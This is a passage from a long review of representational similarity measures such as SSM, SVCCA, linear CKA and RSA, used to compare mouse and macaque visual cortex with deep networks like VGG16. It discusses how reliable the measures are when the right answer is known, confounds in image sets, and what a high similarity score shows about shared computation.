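| Conwell and colleagues | Calcium imaging | RSA | Significant, broadly in the proposed order, W = 0.06 |
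| Conwell and colleagues | Calcium imaging | Regression | Significant, broadly in the proposed order, W = 0.04 |
| Huang and colleagues | Neuropixels | SVCCA | Not significant, p = 0.12 |
| Huang and colleagues | Neuropixels | RSA | Significant, partly against the proposed order |
| Huang and colleagues | Neuropixels | Regression | Significant, partly against the proposed order |

The measure that reveals differences also varies between studies. In the 2019 study, SVCCA gave the clearer evidence that VISp was earlier, but in the study by Huang and colleagues it was the only measure that found no significant differences. The studies used different recordings, neurons and networks, which could explain this, but a strong sequence should be less sensitive to such choices.

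Huang and colleagues also base their case for parallel processing on the networks that matched the mouse best, many of which split the signal into several branches and then recombine it. Networks with such branches scored higher with SVCCA and regression, but the difference with RSA was not significant. This evidence about the brain is indirect because branches within a block of layers do not correspond to particular cortical areas. The networks also differ in other ways. For instance, networks with fewer weights tended to match the mouse better, and branching designs can reduce the number of weights.

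Nayebi and colleagues found that self-supervised networks matched the mouse's visual hierarchy better than networks trained with labels. Their comparison assumes the order of the areas, so it tests the networks and cannot confirm that order.

The areas can differ from one another without forming a sequence. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, looked for the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's. They studied mice, humans and simulated networks, and report that suitable mappings align the same area in different subjects while separating different areas. Conwell and colleagues also found that neurons were more similar within an area than between areas. But networks trained on the kinds of task that best predicted one area tended to predict the others best too, so comparing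 these networks revealed little about what each area specialises in.

*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) reports neurons in all six areas that encode illusory contours, which are edges an animal infers but that are not in the image. Such neurons could get this information through feedback, so finding them in V1 does not show that V1 comes late in the processing sequence. Comparisons with feedforward networks cannot show whether an area computed a signal from its feedforward input or received it as feedback from other areas.

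Researchers broadly agree that VISp comes first in the mouse visual hierarchy, although the evidence from network comparisons is mixed. VISp projects to the higher visual areas, and anatomical models place it at the bottom. Researchers also agree that any hierarchy among the mouse areas is shallower than in primates. Rats may have a clearer hierarchy. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025) describes earlier evidence that object representations grow more complex and more tolerant of changes along the areas beside V1.

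Researchers disagree about how the areas beyond VISp are arranged. Conwell et al. see a weak sequence that matches earlier physiology, while Shi et al. and Huang et al. see a mainly parallel arrangement. The results are consistent with both views, because two areas can work in parallel at different levels of complexity, and an area can pass its output to another without making the features much more complex. Pseudo-depth measures complexity relative to a network and does not show how signals travel between areas. MouseNet could be used to test how much pseudo-depth can reveal, since the order of its 22 regions is known. An analyst could sample units from each region, add realistic noise, and check whether a comparison with VGG16 recovers MouseNet's three levels of visual areas.

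## How the measures perform when the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true order of the mouse areas, so the mouse data cannot show which measure to trust when SSM and SVCCA disagree. Researchers have tested similarity measures in cases where the right answer is known, using networks with identical designs, families of related networks, macaque cortex, and networks used in place of a brain. Linear CKA and RSA, the measures most similar to SSM, usually did well, while SVCCA's results varied much more from test to test.

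### Finding the same layer in a twin network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network, each from different starting weights, to sort the 32×32-pixel photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often the two layers were in the same position. They left out the final layer, which holds the class scores, so each search had nine candidates and a random guess would be right 11% of the time.

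| Measure | Searches that found the right layer |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Linear CKA made about six mistakes in 810 searches. SVCCA with a plain average, the version that Shi and colleagues used, did no better than guessing.

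Matching layers between twin networks is a harder test than matching VGG16 with a sample of itself, where every sampled unit is an exact copy of a unit in the correct layer. Twin networks share no units, so a measure has to score the corresponding layer, which does the same job with different units, above that layer's immediate neighbours. The VGG19 check is between the two in difficulty. Its networks also share no units, but it used only four widely spaced layers and tested only whether a measure recovered their order.

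Layer width probably explains much of SVCCA's failure. In the published architecture, the first two layers have 16,384 units each, and the last layer tested has 64. Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the dimension theorem does not strictly apply, but unrelated layers can still align by chance. Their average squared canonical correlation is roughly the number of units in the wider layer divided by the number of images. This is 0.33 for any comparison with the first two layers, but only about 0.05 between two layers of 2,304 units, so wide layers look similar to every other layer. SVCCA's 99% rule can reintroduce this bias because it keeps more directions from some layers than from others.

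A second experiment supports this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers, networks without convolution that they had trained to translate English into German. All 12 layers they compared had the same width, and the test sentences supplied 75,804 data points, one for each word or word fragment. SVCCA with a plain average now found the right layer in 76% to 90% of searches, depending on where in the layer they read out the activity. Linear CKA ranged from 74% to 96%, and SVCCA was more accurate at two of the four readout points. Transformers differ from convolutional networks in other ways too, so width may not fully explain the difference in results.

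Keeping 40 directions from every layer, as Shi and colleagues did, removes the bias towards wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues tried other variance thresholds, none of which revealed the layer structure, but they did not report results for a fixed number of directions. The 9.9% figure therefore probably exaggerates the weakness of the version used on the mouse. That version is still limited by having only 118 images. Shi and colleagues already had VGG16 networks trained from different starting weights. Matching the layers of two such networks with 118 images, 2,000 sampled units and 40 directions would test the method directly. The same test would be useful for SSM, because linear CKA's success supports SSM only by analogy.

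### Later doubts about linear CKA

Linear CKA can also give badly misleading scores. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with an altered copy of itself. In the copy, they left the responses to some images in place and moved all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

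$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert\bar{\mathbf x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert\mathbf x\rVert^2}}\;\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of images that stay in place, $\bar{\mathbf x}_S$ is their average response in the original, $\overline{\lVert\mathbf x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the responses, and $\gamma$ is the original's effective dimensionality.

Moving a single image far from the rest has the same effect on linear CKA as moving all the rest away from it. With 118 images, a dimensionality of 25 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the score approaches 5/117, or about 0.04, as the outlier moves farther away. The score is this low even though the two representations agree on the other 117 images, because linear CKA weights directions by their variance and the direction separating the outlier from the other images has by far the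 most.

SSM and SVCCA are much less vulnerable to this problem. One image is in only 117 of the 6,903 pairs that SSM ranks, so moving it could lower a perfect score to about 0.90 at worst. In SVCCA, the outlier would take up one of the 40 directions and leave most of the others nearly unchanged.

Outliers of this kind occur in practice. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who traced the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant images. The shift may also have no effect on what a network does, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues also deliberately raised or lowered CKA without changing the networks' behaviour much.

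*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports an experiment that gradually changed a trained image classifier's weights to lower its CKA with the original network while keeping its outputs on 512 images the same. CKA fell below the level of an untrained network, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. Random changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so damage to the network does not explain the drop in CKA.

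Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations with $k$ dimensions and adds strong, irrelevant noise to one of them. If the noise spreads over many units, ordinary linear CKA cannot exceed about $\sqrt{k/P}$ for $P$ data points. With ten dimensions and 118 images, the limit is 0.29. Such noise mainly inflates each image's similarity to itself, so a version of CKA that leaves out these self-similarities should avoid most of the drop in score.

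*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that CKA can change when a distortion alters every distance between images but keeps the distances in the same order. SSM stays the same under distortions that preserve the order of its similarities.

Linear CKA's 99.3% accuracy at finding the right layers still holds for the twin networks, which nobody had altered to manipulate the score. In other settings, one odd image or a change that doesn't affect the rest of the network can produce a low score, and a few dominant images can produce a high one.

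### Telling families of networks apart

Another test of a measure is whether it gives higher scores to pairs of networks of the same kind than to pairs of different kinds. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 35 vision networks in six families. Four families each combined a design (convolutional or transformer) with a training method (with or without labels). The other two, ConvNeXt and Swin, are hybrid designs. All the networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and the comparison used the layer just before the output.

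They scored each measure by how far apart it placed similarities within a family and similarities between families:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each set of similarities. The 2025 paper covered four measures. In a follow-up, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, extended the comparison to seven.

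| Measure | What it compares | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Similarities between images | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Similarities between images | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Individual units, after pairing them up | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Responses, after the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Responses, after any weighted sum | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Best-aligned weighted sums, by importance | 1.55 |
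| SVCCA | Best-aligned weighted sums, equally | 1.02 |

If the similarities follow normal distributions, a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random mixed pair about 76% of the time when d′ is 1.02, and over 99% of the time when d′ is 3.95. These averages over pairs of families somewhat overstate how well the measures perform. When Wu and colleagues pooled all the families in the 2025 paper, the figure for RSA was 93%, probably because typical scores differ between families.

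The first paper describes the last step of RSA as a Spearman correlation, and the second describes it as a Pearson correlation. Both report a d′ of 3.95, so they may describe the same calculation. SSM is therefore close to the best-performing measure whichever description is right.

Wu and colleagues used SVCCA with the 99% rule, so the number of directions again differed between networks, which may explain its low score. Another possible explanation is that different families contain much the same information in a form that weighted sums can extract, and differ mainly in how they arrange it. SVCCA would then be right to find them similar. Wu and colleagues don't determine whether the low score comes from this similarity or from a weakness of the method.

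They also tested the measures on brain scans of four people who saw the same 1,000 photographs. A good measure should give a higher similarity score to the same visual region in different people than to two different regions. Measures that compare image similarities or individual units again did best, and RSA and linear CKA also came closest to recovering the accepted order of the ventral pathway. The researchers excluded both CCA methods because the scans had so many voxels relative to the 1,000 images that the scores were inflated. Shi and colleagues kept only 40 directions to avoid the same problem.

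Combining the measures separated the families far better than any single measure did. Wu and colleagues turned each measure's scores into a network of links between similar models, then repeatedly strengthened the links that several measures supported, which raised d′ to 12.42. Part of this gain comes from the method itself, because pulling similar models together reduces the spread within each cluster.

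The resulting clusters also cast doubt on the test. Convolutional networks trained without labels ended up closer to transformers trained without labels than to convolutional networks trained with labels. If that grouping is correct, a measure that sorted the networks strictly by design would be wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that they assumed families should form separate clusters, although networks from different families may converge.

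*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses six tests to avoid relying on a single assumption. One checks whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from those trained on randomised ones, and another whether layers of a network are less similar the further apart they are. Two others compare similarity with behaviour. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), they take networks that differ only in their random starting point and calculate the rank correlation between the similarity of their last hidden layers and the difference in their accuracy or predictions. The layer-distance test is the most relevant to pseudo-depth, which depends on neighbouring layers being more alike than distant ones.

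### Macaque cortex

Macaque recordings come closer to the mouse problem because they involve real neurons and an accepted order of areas. Chun and colleagues compared V1, V4 and IT with ResNet18 and with CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections. V1 matched early layers best and IT matched late layers best. This held for ordinary CKA, for CKA corrected for a small number of images, and for their own version, which also corrects for a small number of neurons. The corrections changed the scores but not this order, as expected if sampling few neurons lowers every layer's score by the same factor.

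These curves come from 1,000 images but only a sixteenth of the electrodes, or about 60 to 65 per animal across all three areas, although each electrode picks up several neurons. The mouse comparison instead has thousands of neurons and few images.

Huang and colleagues provide the closest test of the SVCCA that Shi and colleagues used, since they also kept 40 directions. They analysed recordings from 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT, made while macaques viewed 3,200 computer-generated images of objects on natural backgrounds. For each network, they found the relative depth of the best-matching layer. In networks with more than 50 layers, V4 matched significantly earlier layers than IT with all three of their measures:

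| Measure | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | −5.45 | 0.0000065 |
| Regression | −8.31 | 0.0000000028 |
| RSA | −3.78 | 0.00069 |

SVCCA with a fixed number of directions can therefore put cortical areas in the right order. But with only two areas, each measure had a 50% chance of getting the order right by luck. As in the mouse studies, the p-values also treat networks as independent observations. The study also used 3,200 images, 27 times as many as the mouse survey's 118. Repeating the analysis on random sets of 118 images would show whether SVCCA and RSA still separate V4 from IT. If they did not, the lack of a clear order in the mouse results would be only weak evidence that the mouse areas have no order.

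### A network in place of the brain

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether these methods could identify the right model of a brain if it were among the candidates. Very different networks had predicted macaque recordings almost equally well, with the standard deviation of their scores below 0.03 in V2, V4 and IT. Either the networks were equally good models, or the scores did not reflect the differences between them.

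Han and colleagues tested the measures by replacing the brain with a network, so that the right answer was known. They used six architectures: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. They took each in turn as the target, sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers, and compared all six candidates with it. The correct candidate had the same architecture as the target but different starting weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the weights were identical. The comparisons used 3,200 images and had no noise, which are better conditions than in any experiment on a real brain.

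With regression, the correct architecture usually had the highest median score, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture did. In some cases, CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet18. An experimenter who trusted that result would conclude that the target had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. Huang and colleagues reason similarly when they suggest that spiking units and parallel branches make networks more like the brain.

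Linear CKA picked the correct architecture for every target, though sometimes by a small margin. The margins widened when Han and colleagues used all the units in each target layer. They did not test SVCCA or a rank-based measure like SSM.

They also varied the images and measured how clearly the correct architecture stood out:

$$\text{identifiability}=\frac{s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{others}}}{s_{\text{correct}}+\bar s_{\text{others}}}$$

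This index is 0.14 when the correct architecture scores 0.8 and the rest average 0.6. It was higher for natural photographs and rendered objects than for textures and noise, even in early layers, and it rose with depth. Han and colleagues recommend more natural images for this reason. However, their set of textures and noise had only 135 images, while the other sets had at least 3,000. Using so few images raises the chance level of ordinary CKA, which would shrink the differences between candidates. The mouse survey used natural photographs, but fewer than 135 of them.

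In practice, no candidate has exactly the brain's architecture, so researchers can only hope to identify its general type. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, leaving out the target's own architecture. Scores varied widely within each type and overlapped between types. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two types for seven layers of ResNet34, seven of a large vision transformer and one of VGG13. Regression scores did not differ significantly for six, one and three layers of these networks, respectively. A study that compared one network of each type could therefore easily pick the wrong type.

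Regression scores may also be near their practical limit. AlexNet predicted macaque neurons about as well as it predicted the units of another AlexNet. If the correct architecture scores no higher than this, a better model of the brain might not score higher either.

Matching a brain area to a layer of VGG16 is a more modest task than identifying an architecture, because researchers don't expect the mouse visual cortex to have VGG16's architecture. The overlap still matters when they use similarity scores to argue for a particular kind of network.

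### How often the measures disagree

Huang and colleagues ranked 81 networks with SVCCA, regression and RSA. No network came first with all three measures on the mouse recordings or on the V4 and IT recordings. For 148 neurons in a face-selective region of macaque cortex, the same two spiking networks were the top two with both SVCCA and regression. With RSA, a transformer and a convolutional network led by a wide margin.

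The measures agreed more often about broad trends than about the best network, but not always:

| Finding | SVCCA | Regression | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 matches earlier layers than IT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Networks with fewer weights match the mouse better | Yes, r = −0.65 | Yes, r = −0.60 | Yes, r = −0.55 |
| Deeper networks match the face region better | Yes, r = 0.66 | Yes, r = 0.63 | Yes, r = 0.53 |
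| Shallower networks match V4 and IT better | Not significant | Yes, r = −0.41 | Yes, r = −0.58 |
| Spiking ResNets match the face region better than ordinary ones | Yes, p = 0.001 | Yes, p = 0.002 | Not significant, p = 0.33 |

The correlations are between a network's similarity score and its number of weights or layers. A study using only RSA would have found no advantage for spiking networks in the face region, and one using only SVCCA would have missed the effect of depth in V4 and IT.

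When Wu and colleagues compared the scores that each measure gave to all pairs of their 35 networks, RSA, linear CKA and soft matching agreed strongly. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA also agreed with each other, but less with the rest. Agreement between SSM and SVCCA is therefore better evidence that a result does not depend on the method than agreement between RSA and linear CKA, which adds little. In the mouse, SSM and SVCCA both placed every area near the middle of VGG16 and gave VISam and VISrl the lowest scores. However, the same problems in the recordings, such as the noisy neurons in those two areas, can still affect both measures.

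### Choosing a measure

Shi and colleagues think the choice between SSM and SVCCA depends on the question. SVCCA suits researchers who want to ignore linear changes to the responses, and SSM suits those who want to ignore changes that preserve the order of the similarities. This is reasonable, but a measure also has to work with the data available.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main difficulty with the mouse data |
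|---|---|---|
| Do two systems find the same images alike? | SSM | A few very active neurons can dominate |
| Can weighted sums of one system's responses match those of the other? | SVCCA | 118 images allow much chance alignment |
| Which layers of two similar networks correspond? | Linear CKA | One unusual image can change the score greatly |
| How well does a layer predict individual neurons? | Regression | It needs enough images to fit and test the weights |

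SSM has stronger indirect support than SVCCA for assigning mouse areas to layers of VGG16. Measures related to SSM did well in all four kinds of test, its chance level is near zero with any number of images, and a single outlier affects it little. However, VGG16's layers produce flat SSM curves, so SSM may miss real differences between areas. SVCCA ordered V4 and IT correctly in the macaque, but with far more than 118 images. With 118 images, a difference in depth that appears only with SVCCA needs confirmation from another measure or from new recordings.

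## What a high similarity score shows about shared computation

A high score between a layer of VGG16 and a mouse visual area could support three different claims:

- The two systems group the images alike, so pairs with similar responses in one have similar responses in the other.
- They carry the same usable information, so a later brain area or network layer could work out the same things about the images from either.
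- They compute their responses by the same steps.

SSM directly tests the claim about grouping, and SVCCA comes closer to testing the claim about usable information, but neither tests whether the network and the visual cortex carry out the same steps.

### What each measure tests

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derived the link between CCA and usable information. Suppose a later stage has to produce a target value for each image by taking a weighted sum of the responses, and call the list of targets $\mathbf z$. If $P$ and $Q$ again hold the two systems' patterns across the images, the best weighted sum of neurons is $PP^{\mathsf T}\mathbf z$ and the best weighted sum of units is $QQ^{\mathsf T}\mathbf z$. When the targets are independent random values with variance 1, the average dot product between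 these two outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(PP^{\mathsf T}\mathbf z)\cdot(QQ^{\mathsf T}\mathbf z)\right]=\sum_i\rho_i^2$$

This variant of SVCCA averages the squared canonical correlations across directions, so it measures how well the best linear readouts of the two systems agree, averaged over all possible targets. Linear CKA can be interpreted similarly, but it penalises large weights, which makes the readouts rely on high-variance patterns.

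The average covers every possible list of 118 numbers, and few such lists correspond to anything a mouse needs to know. The measure also fits the readouts and compares them on the same images, so even unrelated populations score well above zero.

SSM and SVCCA use only a system's responses, so they can't show how the system produced them. Suppose two systems each have a unit that responds with $x-y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the brightness of the left and right halves of an image. One system subtracts $y$ from $x$, while the other adds $x$ and $y$ and then subtracts $2y$. The two units respond identically to every image, so to tell the procedures apart, an experimenter would have to record the intermediate values rather than show more images.

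Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. They reorganised some of the networks by adding a training term that pushed hidden neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. The RSA score was 0.961 between reorganised and ordinary networks and 0.958 between ordinary networks, while linear CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. But the reorganised networks used more separate pathways for each digit, and they recognised 28% of heavily blurred digits, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks.

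The difference in accuracy is small, but it shows that the reorganisation affected behaviour on unfamiliar images. A measure of how neurons group by their responses did detect the change, falling from 0.96 to 0.50. SSM cannot detect this kind of change if the similarities between images stay the same.

### A low score can also mislead

Two systems can carry the same information and still group images differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four neurons that respond to directions around a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

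Suppose the stimuli are the four compass directions. If the neurons prefer exactly those directions, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the Pearson correlation between any two response patterns is −0.33. Turning all the preferences by 45 degrees makes each stimulus activate two neurons. Responses to neighbouring directions then have a correlation of 0, and responses to opposite directions have a correlation of −1. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, and the task favours neither arrangement.

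In this example, the effect shrinks as more neurons fill in the circle. The effect may be harder to avoid with photographs, which differ in much more than one angle. A low SSM therefore does not prove that two systems carry different information.

Training can also change the grouping for reasons unrelated to what a network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many small networks that had each learned to output two features. The RSA scores departed substantially from the ranking expected if RSA tracked computation, in which pairs of networks with the same two features score highest and pairs with one in common come next. This happened because networks represent some features more strongly than others, even when they matter equally for the output.

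### Confounds in the images

Two systems can group images the same way while responding to different features, if those features happen to occur together. Suppose the images are two photographs of birds against a bright sky and two of cars on a dark road. One system has a unit for birds and a unit for cars, and the other has a unit for bright backgrounds and a unit for dark ones. In both systems, the two bird photographs evoke identical responses, as do the two car photographs, so SSM is 1.

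Suppose the experimenter replaces one bird photograph with a bird on a road and one car photograph with a car against the sky. The first system still groups the birds together, but the second groups each bird with a car. SSM falls to −0.5, although neither system has changed.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of images a "modulation effect". Their simplest example describes each image by two features, which give it a position on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two images depends on the distance between their positions $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf y$. In the other, it depends on the angle $\theta$ between them, as seen from the origin. If all the images are at distance 1 from the origin, then

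$$\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf y\rVert^2=2-2\cos\theta$$

If all the images are the same distance from the origin, the two systems rank every pair of images in the same order, and SSM is 1. If the distances from the origin vary, the rankings can differ. For example, images at (1, 0) and (5, 0) are far apart, but the angle between them is zero.

Dujmović and colleagues then produced the effect in VGG16. They trained one copy on ordinary photographs of ten object classes, and other copies on photographs with an added coloured pixel whose position indicated the class. These copies learned to rely on the pixel completely, and their accuracy was near chance without it. When classes that the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together, the copy's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel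 positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities.

A repeat of the experiment used recordings from macaque IT and a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that classified objects only by the patch's position matched IT as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The monkeys had seen the photographs without patches, so they and the network could not have been using the same feature.

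These experiments show that two systems can score highly without sharing features, but not that this is common. The researchers chose the positions of the pixels and patches using the similarities they wanted to match, and such an arrangement is unlikely to arise by accident. They reply to this objection that natural categories form hierarchies that many features follow at once. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than they resemble an aeroplane, so a system that uses only texture may group the three much as one that uses only shape does.

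The mouse survey's 118 photographs could contain confounds of this kind. Brightness, contrast, texture and the proportion of sky all vary between natural scenes, and responses in VGG16 and mouse cortex could each depend on a different one of these properties. An analyst could build a similarity matrix from each property and check which ones correlate with the matrices from both systems.

### Correcting for the input and choosing better images

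One response is to remove the similarity that comes from the pixels both systems receive. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this contribution can be. In the first layer, two networks with weights scrambled by noise had a linear CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a copy retrained on similar photographs had a linear CKA of only 0.95.

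Their correction takes the matrix of similarities between images in a layer, $K$, and subtracts the part that the pixel similarities $K^0$ predict:

$$K'=K-\alpha K^0$$

Regression finds the $\alpha$ that leaves the smallest remainder. Recalculating CKA after correcting both networks gave 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The partial correlation described earlier works on the same principle.

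The correction helped mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested how often pairs of trained networks scored clearly higher on RSA than pairs of scrambled ones. In the second of eight blocks, the correction raised the success rate from 0% or 28%, depending on how they had scrambled the weights, to 100%. From the fourth block onwards, RSA failed with or without the correction. The trained networks had learned from different photographs, so their later layers may really have differed. Still, mouse areas match layers near the middle of VGG16, where there is less evidence that the correction works.

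The correction also removes only what the pixel similarities predict. Two photographs of grass can have the same texture and differ at almost every pixel, so a match based on texture would remain. Dujmović and colleagues note more generally that regression cannot remove a confound nobody has thought of. The correction can also remove real similarity, such as when cortex and a network layer both preserve the layout of light and dark in an image.

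Controlled images test particular confounds more directly. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, a review, describes a set of images in which being an animal was independent of looking like one. Networks grouped these images mainly by whether they showed animals, while human ventral temporal cortex grouped them mainly by appearance. Ordinary photographs would have hidden this difference, because most things that look like animals are animals. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, recommend more RSA studies in which theory guides how the images are manipulated.

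Researchers can also use computer-generated images to separate features. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment with images synthesised to produce the same responses in one model as a set of natural images. The synthetic images did not preserve the usual combinations of features, and on them the first model's similarity to a second model dropped sharply.

Choosing images on which network layers disagree would also make pseudo-depth more informative. An experimenter could search a large collection for 118 photographs on which two layers' similarity matrices have a correlation of only 0.5. The layers' SSM scores with a cortical area could then differ by as much as 1, compared with at most 0.2 when the correlation is 0.98. The result would describe how the area responds to an unusual set of photographs, so the experimenter would also need an ordinary set for comparison.

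### Raising a score by optimisation

Even without a confound, a high score does not guarantee that two systems share the information that matters for a task. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to be more similar to brain recordings from monkeys. Along the way, they checked whether a simple classifier could decode task information, such as an object's category or the direction of a reach, from the artificial data.

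Neurons in the frontal eye field were recorded while a monkey attended to either colour or motion. Linear CKA between these recordings and artificial data approached its maximum of 1 while the artificial data still carried less information than the real neurons about which feature the monkey was attending to. CKA gives most weight to high-variance directions, so data that reproduce those directions score well even if they lack a weaker direction that the task depends on.

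Cloos and colleagues also found no score that was "good" in general. They measured how high a score had to be before the artificial data carried 90% of the task information. For one set of recordings from prefrontal cortex, this threshold ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. The threshold also varied between recordings, since an angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

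They did not test SSM or SVCCA, but SVCCA has a similar weakness. With 40 directions, a system that matched 39 perfectly and lacked the last one would score at least 0.975, even if the missing direction were the only one that distinguished predators from other animals.

VGG16 learned to classify photographs, and nobody adjusted it to match the mouse visual cortex, so its representations may look nothing like data built to exploit a similarity measure. This is a fair defence of a high score when a single network was chosen in advance. It is weaker when researchers compare a hundred networks and report the best one, because the selection favours networks that score well for any reason, including reasons specific to the measure.

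### The case for the method

The best evidence for these comparisons is that they repeatedly recover the order of visual areas in primates. The review of human object recognition reports a similar order in time, with lower layers matching earlier brain activity in MEG recordings than higher layers did.

Simple confounds do not easily explain this pattern. If brightness alone caused the match, every area that tracked brightness should match the same layer. To reproduce the order, a confound would have to change from area to area in step with the network's layers. Training also improves the match, at least with RSA in the mouse, which suggests that architecture and pixels do not fully explain it.

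The measures can arguably be useful without showing that the network and the cortex compute in the same steps. Neuroscientists have few functional labels for areas such as VISpm or VISam, so it helps to know that an area groups photographs more like a middle layer of VGG16 than like the pixels or a set of edge detectors, even if it does so by different means.

This defence is weaker for the mouse than for the macaque, because the mouse results show no clear order that a confound would have to explain. It also supports only a description of an area's responses, not an account of how the area produces them. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), a philosophy paper, argues that different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as the shared one, and that RSA alone cannot determine which is relevant to recognising objects.

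In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between using a network as a tool and proposing it as a computational model of the brain. Accurate prediction may be enough for a tool, but a claim about computation needs more evidence. Their test compares a brain region's pattern of similarity to other regions with a network layer's pattern. For a region $r$ in one person, they calculate its RSA score with each of $N$ regions in another person, which gives a profile of $N$ numbers. They then calculate a network layer's profile in the same way and correlate the two.

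One study compared 47 models with brain scans from ten people who had watched about a thousand short videos. Profiles of similarity across brain regions were very consistent between people. Models with nearly equal scores for a region often had very different profiles, and even the top-ranked models often failed to reproduce the region's own profile. The mouse survey could support a similar test. If VISp is most similar to VISal and VISl, a layer that truly resembles VISp should also be more similar to those two areas than to VISam or VISrl.

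### Comparing decisions image by image

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, narrow the question of usable information to a specific task. To compare two systems on cats and dogs, for example, their method works as follows:

1. Reduce each system's responses to 25 directions.
2. Find the weighted sum of those directions that best separates cats from dogs.
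3. Use it to give every image a score for how dog-like it is.
4. Correlate the two systems' scores across the cats alone, then across the dogs alone.

Calculating the correlation within each category is important because two systems may both classify nearly every image correctly but disagree about which cats look most like dogs. The final value is the average over both categories in each pair and over all pairs. To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons or units in half and divide the correlation between systems by the agreement between the halves.

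They applied this to V4 and IT recordings from two macaques that had seen 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The correlation between the monkeys was 0.57. Across 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was only 0.29. All the network values come from the last layer before the output, so an earlier layer might have agreed better.

The measure gives another reason to care about the shared information, because it concerns a distinction an animal could act on. It is hard to apply to the mouse survey because the animals had no task and the 118 photographs are too few to provide hundreds of examples per category.

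### Mappings no more flexible than those between animals

A regression from a network to the brain can succeed because it is flexible enough to fit almost any responses by combining thousands of units. Thobani and colleagues limit this flexibility by allowing only their "inter-animal transform class", a set of mappings that is strict but still sufficient to predict one animal's responses from another's.

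The mappings also have to work in both directions. Suppose a layer contains a perfect copy of every neuron in an area, plus thousands of units that respond to unrelated features. The layer predicts the area perfectly, but the area cannot predict most of the layer. Two typical animals would not differ like this, so mapping from the area back to the layer reveals a mismatch that ordinary regression from layer to area would miss.

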